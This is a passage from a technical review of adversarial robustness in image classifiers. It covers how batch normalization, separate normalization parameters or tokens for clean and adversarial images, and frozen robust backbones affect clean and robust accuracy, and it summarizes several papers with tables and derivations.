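They explained this with the two-domain hypothesis, which holds that clean and adversarial images come from two different distributions. BN would then work badly in joint training because it has to estimate its statistics from a mixture of the two. To test this, they used mixture BN, which has separate BN layers for clean and adversarial mini-batches but shares all other weights. They also tried group normalization, which computes its means and variances within each image, so no image affects how the network normalizes another.

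| Training images | Normalization | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, 10 steps | Robust accuracy, 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean and adversarial | Shared BN | 78.0% | 56.2% | 20.9% |
| Adversarial only | BN | 62.3% | 52.5% | 39.2% |
| Clean and adversarial | Mixture BN, adversarial layers | 64.4% | 51.8% | 38.3% |
| Clean and adversarial | Group normalization | 67.5% | 52.1% | 39.0% |

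With separate BN layers for clean and adversarial images, joint training almost matched training on adversarial images alone. When tested with its clean BN layers, the same network had 79.3% clean accuracy, slightly above the 78.9% of an ordinary network. Group normalization worked about as well, as one would expect if shared batch statistics caused the problem.

Under ten attack steps, however, the network with shared BN was the most robust of the four. Its robustness disappeared only as the attack got longer, so joint training seems to have made successful perturbations harder to find without removing them. The effect was more extreme when Xie and Yuille trained with a five-step attack. Robust accuracy with shared BN fell from 41.5% under ten steps to 0.0% under 2,000, while the network with separate layers kept 31.2%. The jointly trained network may have learned to recognise the particular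 perturbations it saw in training and treat them differently from clean images, which a longer attack could exploit, but Xie and Yuille did not test this.

Xie and Yuille also compared the stored statistics of the two sets of layers for 20 random channels in one part of the network. The means and variances were clearly larger for adversarial images, which they took as further support for the hypothesis.

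In another experiment, they took the network trained only on adversarial images and adjusted just its BN layers on clean images. Clean accuracy rose from 62.3% to 73%. When they adjusted the BN layers of an ordinary network on adversarial images, its robust accuracy was still 0%. Robust filters can therefore work fairly well on clean images, but adjusting the BN layers did not make ordinary filters robust in this setting.

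### One channel, two distributions

Suppose that the activations of a channel have mean 0 and variance 1 on clean images, and mean 0.5 and variance 2 on adversarial ones. If a mini-batch contains equal numbers of both, the shared mean is 0.25. The shared variance is the average of the two variances plus the variance that comes from the difference in means:

$$\frac{1 + 2}{2} + \frac{(0 - 0.25)^2 + (0.5 - 0.25)^2}{2} = 1.5 + 0.0625 = 1.5625.$$

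The shared standard deviation is 1.25. After the layer subtracts 0.25 and divides by 1.25, the clean activations have mean −0.2 and variance 0.64, and the adversarial ones have mean 0.2 and variance 1.28. Neither group has the mean of 0 and variance of 1 that BN is supposed to produce. If the activations are Gaussian and a ReLU follows directly, it lets through about 40% of the clean values and 57% of the adversarial ones. With separate statistics, it would let through half of each.

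Even a perfect estimate of the shared statistics would describe the mixture of clean and adversarial images, and so fit neither kind. Ivolgina, Fletcher and Vemuri (2025), in *Admissibility of Stein Shrinkage for Batch Normalization*, address a different problem, the noise in statistics from small batches, which would remain even if every image came from a single distribution. They replaced the sample mean and variance with shrinkage estimates, which pull noisy values towards a common point. They proved that these have lower average squared error under attacks modelled as random noise with thin tails, and reported state-of-the-art results on classification and segmentation with and without attacks.

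It is also unclear why a poor fit should matter. After training, the statistics are constant, so a BN layer only multiplies each activation by one number and adds another. The learned scale and offset can compensate for any constant error in the statistics. A conflict arises only if clean and adversarial images need different scales and offsets, and the example does not show that they do.

### Adversarial images as extra training data

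*Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* introduced mixture BN as part of AdvProp, a method that uses adversarial examples to raise clean accuracy rather than adversarial robustness. At each training step, AdvProp uses an auxiliary set of BN layers both to generate adversarial images and to train on them, and uses the main set to train on clean images. After training, it discards the auxiliary layers, which had added only 0.5% to the number of parameters in EfficientNet-B7, the largest network in the main comparison.

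AdvProp raised the ImageNet accuracy of EfficientNet-B7 from 84.5% to 85.2%. For ResNet-152, joint training with shared BN lowered clean accuracy by 2.0 points, while AdvProp raised it by 0.8. The separate layers mattered less in larger EfficientNets. They were worth 0.9 points over shared BN in the smallest network, B0, but only 0.1 in B7. (The budget was at most 4/255 in these comparisons, much smaller than Xie and Yuille's.)

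The paper also tried to measure the gap by running clean images through the normalization layers meant for adversarial images. Accuracy fell by 3.4 points in B0 and by 1.9 in B7, which the paper interpreted as a smaller distribution mismatch in larger networks. However, the two sets of layers differ in their learned scales and offsets as well as in their statistics, so a mismatch between the image distributions is only one possible reason for the drop.

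Separate layers also help with images that aren't adversarial. Adding a third set of BN layers, for clean images altered by ordinary augmentations such as rotation and shearing, raised B0's accuracy from 77.6% to 77.9%.

### Shared statistics with separate scales and offsets

Mixture BN changes two things at once, because each set of BN layers has its own statistics and its own learned scales and offsets. Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal (2022), in *Revisiting Adapters with Adversarial Training*, separated the two. They trained ResNet-50 jointly on clean and adversarial ImageNet images with a budget of 4/255. Their attack was untargeted, so any wrong label counted as a success. This makes it harder to resist than an attack with the same budget that must produce one randomly chosen label.

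With fully shared BN, robust accuracy fell to almost zero by the end of training, but with two complete sets of BN layers it was above 34%. Rebuffi and colleagues then let clean and adversarial images share their statistics but gave each kind its own scales and offsets. Robust accuracy matched that of the two complete sets, so separate statistics are not necessary.

They also tested group normalization and layer normalization, which computes one mean and variance over all of an image's features at a given layer. Neither uses batch statistics, so if the two-domain hypothesis were right, joint training should have worked with both. Instead, robust accuracy was unstable during training and fell to nearly zero by the end. It recovered when clean and adversarial images had separate scales and offsets.

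The group normalization result contradicts the 39.0% that Xie and Yuille found. Rebuffi and colleagues attributed the difference to their stronger, untargeted attack, which would mean that the earlier network only appeared robust. That is plausible, but the two groups also trained differently. Rebuffi and colleagues trained with two attack steps in their main experiments, compared with 30 for Xie and Yuille. Xie and Yuille's own results show that joint training is much more fragile when the training attack has few steps, so the weaker training attack may explain some of the difference.

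A more basic objection is that separate scales and offsets can replace separate statistics. In the example above, suppose the shared layer turns a clean activation $x$ into $\hat{x} = (x - 0.25)/1.25$. A scale of 1.25 and an offset of 0.25 then recover $x$, which already has mean 0 and variance 1. For adversarial activations, a scale of 0.884 and an offset of −0.177 also give mean 0 and variance 1. The ResNet-50 result shows that a network does not need to store separate statistics, but the separate scales and offsets might still be correcting a difference in means and variances.

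One way to check this is to use instance normalization, which rescales every channel of every image separately. Before the scale and offset are applied, each channel therefore has mean 0 and variance 1 for clean and adversarial images alike. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training*, used it in joint training of a 26-layer ResNet on ImageNet, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Robust accuracy under 20-step PGD was 11.06%, barely better than the 10.55% with shared BN. Removing the difference in means and variances thus did little to improve robustness, although instance normalization also discards information about an image's style, which may have reduced accuracy.

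### A switch made of 768 numbers

One experiment by Rebuffi and colleagues used a vision transformer with 86 million parameters. Besides the vectors that represent the image's patches, the network processes a learned vector called the classification token. In this version, the final classifier averages the patch vectors and does not use the token, so the token can affect the prediction only by changing how the network processes the patches.

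Rebuffi and colleagues trained two tokens of 768 numbers each, one for clean images and one for adversarial images, and shared everything else, including the normalization layers. Inserting the clean token puts the network in clean mode, and inserting the adversarial token puts it in robust mode.

| Training | Mode | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | | 82.64% | 0% |
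| Adversarial images only | | 76.88% | 56.19% |
| Joint, everything shared | | 82.37% | 0% |
| Joint, separate tokens | Clean | 83.56% | 0.01% |
| Joint, separate tokens | Robust | 77.69% | 49.87% |

Swapping 768 parameters turns a network with almost no robustness into one that classifies half of the attacked images correctly. Separating more parameters made little difference. Robust accuracy was 50.02% when clean and adversarial images had their own scales and offsets in every normalization layer, about 38,000 parameters in all.

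Sharing still reduced robustness, leaving robust mode 6.3 points less robust than a network trained only on adversarial images. Giving adversarial images 60% of the weight in the loss reduced the difference to 4.0 points and slightly raised accuracy in clean mode, to 83.76%. Separate tokens alone are not sufficient, since robust mode had 0% robust accuracy when training used one-step attacks.

### How large is the difference in statistics?

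*Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) added the missing combination, separate statistics with shared scales and offsets. Its results are for ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and tested with AutoAttack. Where a network had two sets of statistics, scales or offsets, the table gives the results with the set for adversarial images.

| Statistics | Scales and offsets | Clean, 8/255 | Robust, 8/255 | Clean, 16/255 | Robust, 16/255 |
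|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Shared | 88.06% | 7.03% | 93.70% | 0.48% |
| Separate | Separate | 82.77% | 46.19% | 61.84% | 23.14% |
| Shared | Separate | 81.86% | 44.63% | 60.02% | 23.43% |
| Separate | Shared | 85.49% | 42.96% | 55.91% | 10.64% |

Separate scales and offsets were enough to recover robustness at both budgets, which confirms, on another dataset, the finding of Rebuffi and colleagues. At the smaller budget, 8/255, separate statistics were nearly enough too, raising robust accuracy from 7.03% to 42.96%. Either change recovers most of the robustness at that budget, so Zhang and colleagues' description of their results as a refutation of the emphasis on statistics seems too strong there.

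These results also cast doubt on an exception that Xie and Yuille made for small datasets such as CIFAR-10, where they wrote that joint training with shared BN could be robust and suggested that the gap is smaller. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the fully shared network had 49.75% accuracy under ten-step PGD at 8/255 but only 7.03% under AutoAttack, so the exception may be partly an artefact of weak attacks.

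Zhang and colleagues next tried normalizing clean images with adversarial statistics, and vice versa, throughout joint training. At 16/255, robust accuracy was 22.40%, almost the same as with matching statistics. Accurate statistics for adversarial images are evidently unnecessary, as long as the network can adapt to the ones it gets.

They also found a flaw in the comparison of stored means and variances. Activations reach a deep BN layer after passing through earlier BN layers, which in mixture BN have different scales for the two kinds of image. If one set of layers multiplies a channel by 1 and the other by 2, the variance after the multiplication is four times as large in the second set, even when both receive identical images. A difference in the stored statistics can therefore come from the scales in earlier layers rather than from the images.

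When Zhang and colleagues sent clean and adversarial images through the same scales and offsets, the means and variances for the two sets were close. The difference was not significantly larger than the one between clean images and images with random noise of the same size. Random noise rarely fools a network, so a shift of this kind cannot explain why adversarial images are hard to classify.

This need not conflict with the two-sample tests that found clear differences in activations. Those tests compare whole patterns of activation, and two sets of images can match in the mean and variance of every channel while differing in which channels are active together. Gao and colleagues also tested ordinary classifiers, whereas Zhang and colleagues measured networks trained to resist attacks, whose activations should change less under attack.

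### From two domains to two tasks

Zhang and colleagues proposed replacing the two-domain hypothesis with a two-task hypothesis. On this view, joint training requires a network to perform one task for clean accuracy and another for robustness, and separate parameters help because the tasks require different computations. Based on the feature account of Ilyas and colleagues, the difference might be that a network should use non-robust features on clean images and ignore them on adversarial ones, even if the features' means and variances have not changed.

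Walter, Stutz and Schiele (2022) provided some direct evidence for this in *On Fragile Features and Batch Normalization in Adversarial Training*. They took an ordinary 20-layer CIFAR-10 network and adjusted only parts of its BN layers on adversarial images with a budget of 8/255, keeping all other weights fixed. They then ran AutoAttack on 1,000 test images.

| Parts adjusted on adversarial images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
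|---|---|---|
| None | 95.9% | 0.2% |
| BN statistics | 93.7% | 0.4% |
| BN scales and offsets | 22.9% | 14.7% |
| BN statistics, scales and offsets | 70.3% | 29.5% |
| Whole network, adversarial training | 82.3% | 41.6% |

Correcting the statistics in the BN layers did not make the network more robust, which suggests that adversarial images do not fool it mainly by shifting its activations. Also adjusting the scales and offsets, which make up 0.15% of the parameters, gave the network more than two-thirds of the robustness of full adversarial training. The factor by which a BN layer multiplies a channel, $\gamma/\sqrt{\sigma^2 + c}$, became smaller on average, and Walter and colleagues concluded that the network had gained robustness by turning off some of its fragile features.

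The same method reached only 2.0% robust accuracy when the filters were random, so the ordinary network must have contained some robust features to select from. Ordinary networks trained on harder problems may not contain such features. Xie and Yuille got 0% robust accuracy when they adjusted the BN layers of an ordinary ImageNet network, though their perturbation budget was twice as large.

The two-task hypothesis is rather loose, because any two kinds of data with different best parameters could count as two tasks. It also preserves part of the original idea, since networks do seem to need some separate parameters for each kind of image, and Rebuffi and colleagues still call the two kinds "domains". The experiments count against the claim that the difficulty lies in estimating a mean and a variance. That explanation is still in use, however. *DisCoPatch* (2025), a method for detecting unusual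 inputs, attributes BN's weakness in adversarial settings to the distinct distributions of clean and adversarial samples.

### Choosing a mode at test time

A network with two modes needs a way to choose between them, because adversarial images are not labeled as such. In the CIFAR-10 experiments at 8/255, the network with two complete sets of BN layers had 46.19% robust accuracy with its adversarial layers and 0.10% with its clean ones. Using the adversarial layers for every image avoids this loss of robustness but lowers clean accuracy from 94.91% to 82.77%. A detector could choose the mode for each image, but an attacker who knows about the detector can try to fool it too.

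AdvProp avoids the problem by giving up on robustness and always using the clean layers. Another answer is to interpolate between the two sets of parameters:

$$\phi = \lambda\,\phi_{\text{clean}} + (1 - \lambda)\,\phi_{\text{adv}},$$

where $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1. With $\lambda = 0.5$, for example, the transformer uses the average of its two tokens. Rebuffi and colleagues found that changing $\lambda$ traded clean accuracy smoothly for robustness. This works only because the two modes have nearly all their weights in common. When they averaged two independently trained transformers, one ordinary and one robust, both accuracies collapsed. Running the network in both modes and averaging the predictions gave a somewhat better trade-off than averaging the tokens, but it doubles the computation.

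Interpolated tokens also helped on inputs that weren't adversarial. With $\lambda = 0.9$, average accuracy over eight ImageNet test sets, including sketches and corrupted images, was 61.23%, compared with 55.84% for an ordinarily trained transformer. But interpolation still trades clean accuracy for robustness, and with BN layers the loss can be large for a small gain. Wang and colleagues tested interpolated BN layers in the 26-layer ResNet. With the clean layers alone, clean accuracy was 69.71% and robust accuracy under a stronger variant of PGD was 0%. Giving the adversarial layers 90% of the weight changed these figures to 57.08% and 6.27%.

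Wang and colleagues proposed removing BN. They used a ResNet that standardises its weights instead of its activations and trained it jointly on clean and adversarial images. Their ResNet-50 had 74.06% clean accuracy, 2.00 points below an ordinary network but above the 59.28% from joint training with shared BN. Its robust accuracy at 8/255 was 22.45% under 20-step PGD, compared with 13.57% for shared BN.

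There are reasons to doubt that robustness figure. Under a fast version of AutoAttack, it fell to 9.36%, and the shared-BN network's robustness fell to 6.23%. Rebuffi and colleagues warn that removing BN in this way reduces robustness against stronger attacks, and cite a discussion in the method's public code repository. In their own experiments, every jointly trained network without separate parameters lost nearly all of its robustness, whichever normalization it used. The gain in clean accuracy looks more reliable than the gain in robustness.

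A third approach uses separate layers only during training. Waseda, Chang and Echizen (2024), in *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off*, send adversarial images through the main BN layers and clean images through auxiliary ones. An extra term in the loss pulls the features of each adversarial image towards those of its clean original. At test time, all images go through the main layers, so there is no need to choose between the two sets.

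On CIFAR-10, their ResNet-18 had 87.82% clean accuracy and 49.02% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 83.77% and 42.42% for standard adversarial training. Other parts of the method contributed to these gains. In a simpler version, separate BN layers alone raised robust accuracy from 46.50% to 47.96% in ResNet-18 and from 41.17% to 47.31% in a wider network, and raised clean accuracy by about one percentage point in both. The method still doesn't recover all of the lost clean accuracy. When Waseda and colleagues tested a finished network through its auxiliary layers, clean accuracy rose from 87.93% to 92.84%, but robust accuracy under 20-step PGD fell from 52.13% to 1.98%.

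In CIFAR-10 experiments by Zhang and colleagues, one network had separate normalization statistics for clean and adversarial inputs but shared scales and offsets. At 8/255, the clean statistics gave 89.22% clean and 42.95% robust accuracy, so there was no need to switch between the two sets of statistics. At 16/255, however, the clean statistics gave 0% robust accuracy.

One could also avoid the choice by recomputing the statistics from each test batch. This creates a new weakness, because every image in a batch then affects how the network normalizes the others. If an attacker raises a channel by 1 in half of the images, the batch mean rises by 0.5, and the network subtracts an extra 0.5 from the unaltered images. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) describes such an attack, in which perturbing some images in a batch helps push others that carry a trigger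 towards a label the attacker chose. Work on switching also continues, and *UNIFY* (2026) proposes switching between BN layers to combine several kinds of learning in one model.

### Batch normalization and non-robust features

BN also seems to make networks more vulnerable when training includes no adversarial images, and so no mixture for BN to estimate. Benz, Zhang and Kweon (2020), in *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability*, trained ordinary networks with and without BN. In a CIFAR-10 ResNet-50, BN raised clean accuracy from 92.15% to 95.60% and lowered robust accuracy from 29.24% to 9.15% against perturbations with a Euclidean length of at most 0.25. In an ImageNet ResNet-50, it raised clean accuracy from 71.60% to 76.54% and lowered robust accuracy from 28.00% to 19.50%.

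Normalization methods that don't use batch statistics also reduced robustness. With layer normalization, the CIFAR-10 network had only 7.24% robust accuracy, even though its clean accuracy, 90.37%, was lower than without any normalization. The loss of robustness is therefore not just a trade-off for higher accuracy, and it cannot come from mixing images in a batch.

Benz and colleagues proposed that normalization makes networks rely more on non-robust features. They trained networks on relabelled adversarial images like those of Ilyas and colleagues. A ResNet-18 with BN learned from these images after about 25 passes through the data, while one without BN never did better than chance. They also built a dataset in which robust features indicated one class and non-robust features another. At first, the network with BN predicted the class indicated by the robust features on about 80% of test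 images, but it later came to rely more on the non-robust ones. The network without BN relied on the robust features throughout.

The first of these results could simply mean that networks without BN are harder to train. The second is more convincing because the network without BN did learn, but from different features. Attack transfer provides similar evidence. Adversarial examples made for an ImageNet ResNet-50 without BN fooled six other networks 90.3% of the time on average, compared with 74.2% for those made for the version with BN. This fits the earlier finding that slightly robust networks are better sources of transferable attacks.

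One plausible mechanism is that BN gives all channels the same variance. Suppose a channel that responds to a faint pattern has a standard deviation of 0.02 on clean images, and an attack can shift it by 0.04. Without BN, the next layer would need a weight 50 times as large to use this channel as much as one with a standard deviation of 1. BN divides the channel by 0.02, which makes the pattern as easy to use as any other and increases the attack's shift from 0.04 to 2. Non-robust features tend to lie in directions along which images vary little, so this rescaling should favour them. Benz and colleagues did not test this explanation.

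Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues (2026), in *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization*, showed how far such amplification can go. They studied the Lipschitz constant, the largest possible ratio between a change in a network's output and the change in its input that causes it. For a network $F_m$ with $m$ normalized layers, they proved that one can choose weights such that

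$$\mathrm{Lip}(F_m) \ge C e^{km}$$

for positive constants $C$ and $k$. The bound holds even if the weights of each layer only rotate or reflect its input and there are no activation functions, so normalization must cause the growth. Exponential growth adds up quickly. If each layer amplified a change by a factor of just 1.1, 50 layers would amplify it about 117 times.

The proof compares an input whose columns are linearly dependent, and which therefore lacks some directions, with a nearly identical input that contains a trace of a missing direction. Repeated normalization enlarges this trace until the outputs are far apart. Noise that adds new directions to an image should therefore do more harm than equally strong noise confined to the image's existing directions, and experiments on handwritten digits, clothing images and CIFAR-10 confirmed this. However, the theorem covers the worst case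 for specially chosen weights, and it applies to layers that compute their statistics from the current input. Deployed BN layers normally use fixed statistics, so the theorem only partly explains their vulnerability.

BN has this effect only under some kinds of training. When Benz and colleagues trained only on adversarial images, robust accuracy was about the same with and without BN, presumably because such training penalises non-robust features whether or not they are easy to learn. The effect could return when someone adapts a robust network to a new task with clean images. Some transfer methods therefore freeze the BN layers, and one called TWINS keeps the old statistics in one branch of the network and computes new ones in another.

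Freezing only the normalization statistics may not preserve a backbone's robustness during fine-tuning. In the CIFAR-10 network with shared statistics and separate scales and offsets, switching to the clean scales and offsets lowered robust accuracy at 8/255 from 44.63% to 0.04%, although the filters and statistics stayed the same. Fine-tuning on clean images could therefore remove robustness by changing only the scales and offsets, which are a tiny share of the backbone's parameters.

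## Reusing a frozen robust backbone on a new task

Linear probing keeps every parameter of the backbone fixed, including the scales and offsets, so training on clean images cannot undo the backbone's adversarial training. If robustness still drops, the cause must be how the old features respond to the new images or how the new final layer uses those features.

### Robustness that comes with the features

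Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially robust transfer learning*, first looked for the layers that make a network robust. They took adversarially trained CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks with 17 blocks of layers, reset the last few blocks to random weights, and retrained only those blocks on clean images. Robust accuracy did not fall when they retrained only the last blocks, but it dropped suddenly as they retrained more blocks. They concluded that robustness comes mainly from the features, not the final layer.

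They then added a new final layer to robust backbones and trained that layer on clean images from another task. The last column of the table is robust accuracy divided by clean accuracy, roughly the share of correctly classified images that stay correct under attack.

| Old task → new task | Budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Share surviving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 → CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 72.05% | 17.70% | 25% |
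| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 41.59% | 11.63% | 28% |
| Half of CIFAR-100 → same half | 8/255 | 64.96% | 25.16% | 39% |
| Half of CIFAR-100 → other half | 8/255 | 58.48% | 15.86% | 27% |
| ImageNet → CIFAR-10 | 5/255 | 88.33% | 22.66% | 26% |
| ImageNet → CIFAR-100 | 5/255 | 68.88% | 15.21% | 22% |

With ordinary backbones, robust accuracy never exceeded 0.05%. Some robustness therefore does transfer, without a single adversarial example from the new task.

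Much of the robustness is lost in the transfer, though. Adversarial training on the enlarged CIFAR-10 images, with the same architecture and budget, gave 53.11% robust accuracy, more than twice the 22.66% from linear probing. Shafahi and colleagues pointed out that 22.66% is most of the ImageNet network's robust accuracy on its own task, which was roughly 27%. But ImageNet has a thousand classes, and the network's clean accuracy there was only 59.05%. About 46% of its correct answers on ImageNet stayed correct under attack, compared with 26% on CIFAR-10.

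The split of CIFAR-100 is the most informative comparison because both halves have the same image size and come from the same collection, so little changes except the classes. The surviving share still falls from 39% to 27%. New classes alone can apparently reduce robustness, although with only one random split, one half may have been harder.

Shafahi and colleagues also tried deeper classifiers on top of the frozen backbone. With five hidden layers, even an ordinary ImageNet backbone seemed slightly robust, with 6.61% accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-100. They suspected that the network was so confident that PGD had almost no gradient to follow. The Carlini-Wagner attack, whose loss does not flatten out in this way, reduced that accuracy to 0.00%, while classifiers on the robust backbone stayed robust against it. A new classifier can therefore make a transferred network look more robust than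 it is.

### The adversarial sensitivity score

Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, worked out how the robustness of a final layer depends on the features below it. They write the network as $f(x) = W g(x)$, where $g$ is the backbone and each row $W_i$ of the matrix $W$ turns the features into a score for class $i$. Their adversarial sensitivity score is the average largest distance that an allowed perturbation can move the features:

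$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{\|\delta\| < \varepsilon} \left\| g(x_i + \delta) - g(x_i) \right\|_2.$$

The score needs no labels and no final layer, so one can estimate it before training anything on the new task. It is also an upper bound on the transport distance between clean and adversarial features, just as the budget $\varepsilon$ bounds that distance in pixel space.

The first theorem limits how much an attack can raise the average loss. For cross-entropy, with probability at least $1 - \rho$ over the choice of $n$ sample images,

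$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} - \mathcal{L} \;\le\; 2 \max_i \|W_i\|_2 \; s \;+\; C\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\rho)}{2n}},$$

where $C$ is the largest value the loss can take. The proof has three steps.

1. Suppose an attack moves an image's features by a vector $v$. The score of class $i$ changes by $W_i v$, which is at most $\|W_i\|_2\|v\|_2$ by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality.
2. Cross-entropy is $-f_y + \log\sum_j e^{f_j}$. If no class score changes by more than $t$, neither part changes by more than $t$, so the loss changes by at most $2t$.
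3. Averaging over the sample gives the term with $s$. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to stray from the true one, gives the last term.

For a fixed set of images the last term disappears, so one can divide the measured loss gap by $2\max_i\|W_i\|_2$ and compare the result with $s$. When Nern and colleagues moved a robust CIFAR-100 backbone to CIFAR-10, the attack raised the loss by 0.74 and the longest row of $W$ had length 4.4. Dividing 0.74 by 2 × 4.4 gives 0.08, well below the score of 0.98.

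The bound holds, but it is about twelve times too large. It allows the loss to rise by 2 × 4.4 × 0.98, or about 8.6. The clean loss was 0.82, and guessing uniformly among ten classes gives a loss of 2.3, so the bound would have held even if the attack had reduced the classifier to uniform guessing. On the other five combinations of backbone and task, the bound was between about 14 and 55 times too large. The proof assumes that the features always move as far as possible and in the direction that the longest row of $W$ amplifies most, and real attacks rarely achieve both.

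The second theorem concerns individual images. If the network predicts class $y$ for $x$, no allowed perturbation can change the prediction as long as

$$\max_{\|\delta\|<\varepsilon}\|g(x+\delta) - g(x)\|_2 \;<\; \min_{j \ne y} \frac{f(x)_y - f(x)_j}{\|W_y - W_j\|_2}.$$

The right-hand side is the distance from the image's features to the nearest decision boundary. The proof again uses Cauchy-Schwarz. Moving the features by $v$ changes the lead of class $y$ over class $j$ by at most $\|W_y - W_j\|_2\|v\|_2$, so a lead larger than that stays positive. For example, if the lead is 3 and $\|W_y - W_j\|_2 = 2$, the features must move by at least 1.5 before the prediction can change.

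Nern and colleagues tested both theorems with a CIFAR-100 backbone at a perturbation budget of 8/255 and an ImageNet backbone at 1/255. Fashion-MNIST contains small greyscale pictures of clothing, and Intel Image contains photographs of scenes such as forests and streets.

| Backbone | New task | Sensitivity score | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Images meeting the condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
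| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.98 | 70.9% | 42.2% | 13.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | Intel Image | 1.05 | 78.5% | 56.8% | 26.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | 2.11 | 84% | 56.2% | 10.1% |
| ImageNet | Intel Image | 2.75 | 91.2% | 85.3% | 56.2% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 15.7 | 92% | 16% | 0.1% |
| ImageNet | Fashion-MNIST | 53.2 | 87% | 0% | 0% |

Every image that met the second theorem's condition survived the attack, but so did many that failed it. Meeting the condition in practice does not guarantee robustness, because Nern and colleagues estimated the largest movement with PGD, which may underestimate it.

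They also use the first theorem to argue for penalising large weights in the final layer. On CIFAR-10, such a penalty shortened the longest row of the CIFAR-100 backbone's final layer from 4.4 to 2.1 and reduced the loss gap from 0.74 to 0.46. However, halving every weight in $W$ would leave all predictions unchanged, with or without an attack, and would usually shrink the loss gap too. A smaller gap is therefore weak evidence that the penalty makes more predictions survive an attack.

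### How a new task enlarges the gap

The ImageNet backbone's results varied widely between tasks. Its score was 1.27 on ImageNet and about twice that on Intel Image, where accuracy fell by only 5.9 points under attack. On CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, the score was many times higher and robustness nearly or completely disappeared, even though clean accuracy was about as high as on Intel Image.

The failure depends on the combination of this backbone and the Fashion-MNIST images. The dataset's difficulty alone doesn't explain it, since the CIFAR-100 backbone reached 56.2% on Fashion-MNIST with eight times the budget.

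Reusing a frozen robust backbone involves both a task shift, from the backbone's old images and classes to the new ones, and a clean-adversarial gap on the new images. These two shifts are not independent, because the same budget moved the features clearly different distances on different tasks. But the three tasks differ in content, image size and classes at once, so comparing them cannot show which difference matters.

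Nern and colleagues therefore ran a more controlled test. They kept the CIFAR-100 backbone, classes and budget the same, but added noise or zoom blur to the images and trained a new final layer on each altered version.

| CIFAR-100 images | Sensitivity score | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.835 | 67.3% | 46.8% |
| Strongest noise | 0.949 | 63.6% | 40.9% |
| Strongest zoom blur | 1.195 | 63.9% | 35.5% |

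Noise and blur lowered clean accuracy by almost the same amount, but blur raised the score by 43% and noise by only 14%. Blur also lowered robust accuracy by about twice as many points as noise did. At milder settings, the score rose less and robust accuracy fell less. Changing the images can thus enlarge the clean-adversarial gap even when the classes and the attack budget stay the same. A plausible reason is that adversarial training keeps the features steady only around images like those in the training set.

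The score is still a rough guide. Nern and colleagues enlarged the 32-by-32 CIFAR-10 images to 256 by 256 for the ImageNet backbone. When they enlarged the images only to 128 by 128, robust accuracy rose from 16% to 57%, while the score fell only from 15.7 to 12.7. The attack seems to act on the enlarged image. If so, the attacker has a quarter as many pixels to change at 128 by 128, which in the linear account would alone weaken the attack considerably. Part of the collapse on CIFAR-10 may therefore come from the resizing rather than from unfamiliar content.

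Shafahi and colleagues had earlier obtained quite different results on the same pair of datasets. They kept 22.66% robust accuracy with a budget five times as large, so the outcome must also depend on the backbone or on the method used to enlarge the images.

Scores are also not comparable between backbones, because doubling every feature and halving $W$ doubles the score without changing the classifier. Even for a single backbone, ranking tasks by score can mislead. The CIFAR-100 backbone had twice as high a score on Fashion-MNIST as on CIFAR-10, yet its robust accuracy was 14 points higher on Fashion-MNIST. The second theorem suggests that this happens because robustness depends on how far the features move relative to their distance from the decision boundary. Nern and colleagues found that the score before transfer did not predict the result of full fine-tuning, which changes the features.

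### When the new images allow less robustness

Some of the robustness lost on a new task may be due to the task's images rather than the backbone. Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019) altered images in ways that preserve their meaning and adversarially trained a new network on each altered version of the dataset (*On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*). Their experiments don't test transfer, but they measure how much robustness is attainable on a given kind of image.

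One alteration, saturation, pushes pixel values towards 0 or 1:

$$\hat{x} = \frac{\mathrm{sgn}(2x-1)\,|2x-1|^{2/p}}{2} + \frac{1}{2}.$$

At $p = 2$ the image stays the same. At $p = 16$, pixel values of 0.4 and 0.6 become about 0.09 and 0.91, so the contrast between them is four times as large, while the attacker's budget is still 8/255. Clean accuracy hardly changed for ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, but for adversarially trained ones it fell from 85.4% to 80.0%, while robust accuracy rose from 43.2% to 79.7%. Changing image brightness also changed robust accuracy noticeably.

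Changing a dataset can make its images harder to classify but make robustness easier to achieve. Replacing Fashion-MNIST pictures with outlines of their edges lowered the clean accuracy of ordinary networks from 92.7% to 88.3%, but raised the robust accuracy of adversarially trained networks from 65.3% to 86.6%.

Ding and colleagues also gave a theoretical example. Suppose images are spread uniformly over all possible pixel values, and the label depends only on whether the first value exceeds 0.5. The best classifier makes no errors on clean images, and an attack with budget $\varepsilon$ succeeds on a fraction $2\varepsilon$ of them. Now suppose the label depends on whether the average of all $d$ values exceeds 0.5. The best classifier is still perfect on clean images, but the attack succeeds on a fraction of at least

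$$1 - \frac{1}{4d\varepsilon^2}.$$

With 3,072 values and a budget of 8/255, the two fractions are 6.3% and at least 91.7%. As in the linear account, this is because many small changes add up.

Real images are not uniform, and Ding and colleagues could not fully explain their experiments. Saturated images leave an attacker less room because many pixels are already at the limit, but letting the attack exceed that limit made no significant difference. Larger distances between classes did not fully explain the results either. The experiments do show that robust accuracy on the old task is a poor standard for judging a transfer. Adversarial training on the new task is a better one. Measured against it, the ImageNet backbone of Shafahi and colleagues still lost more than half of the attainable robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

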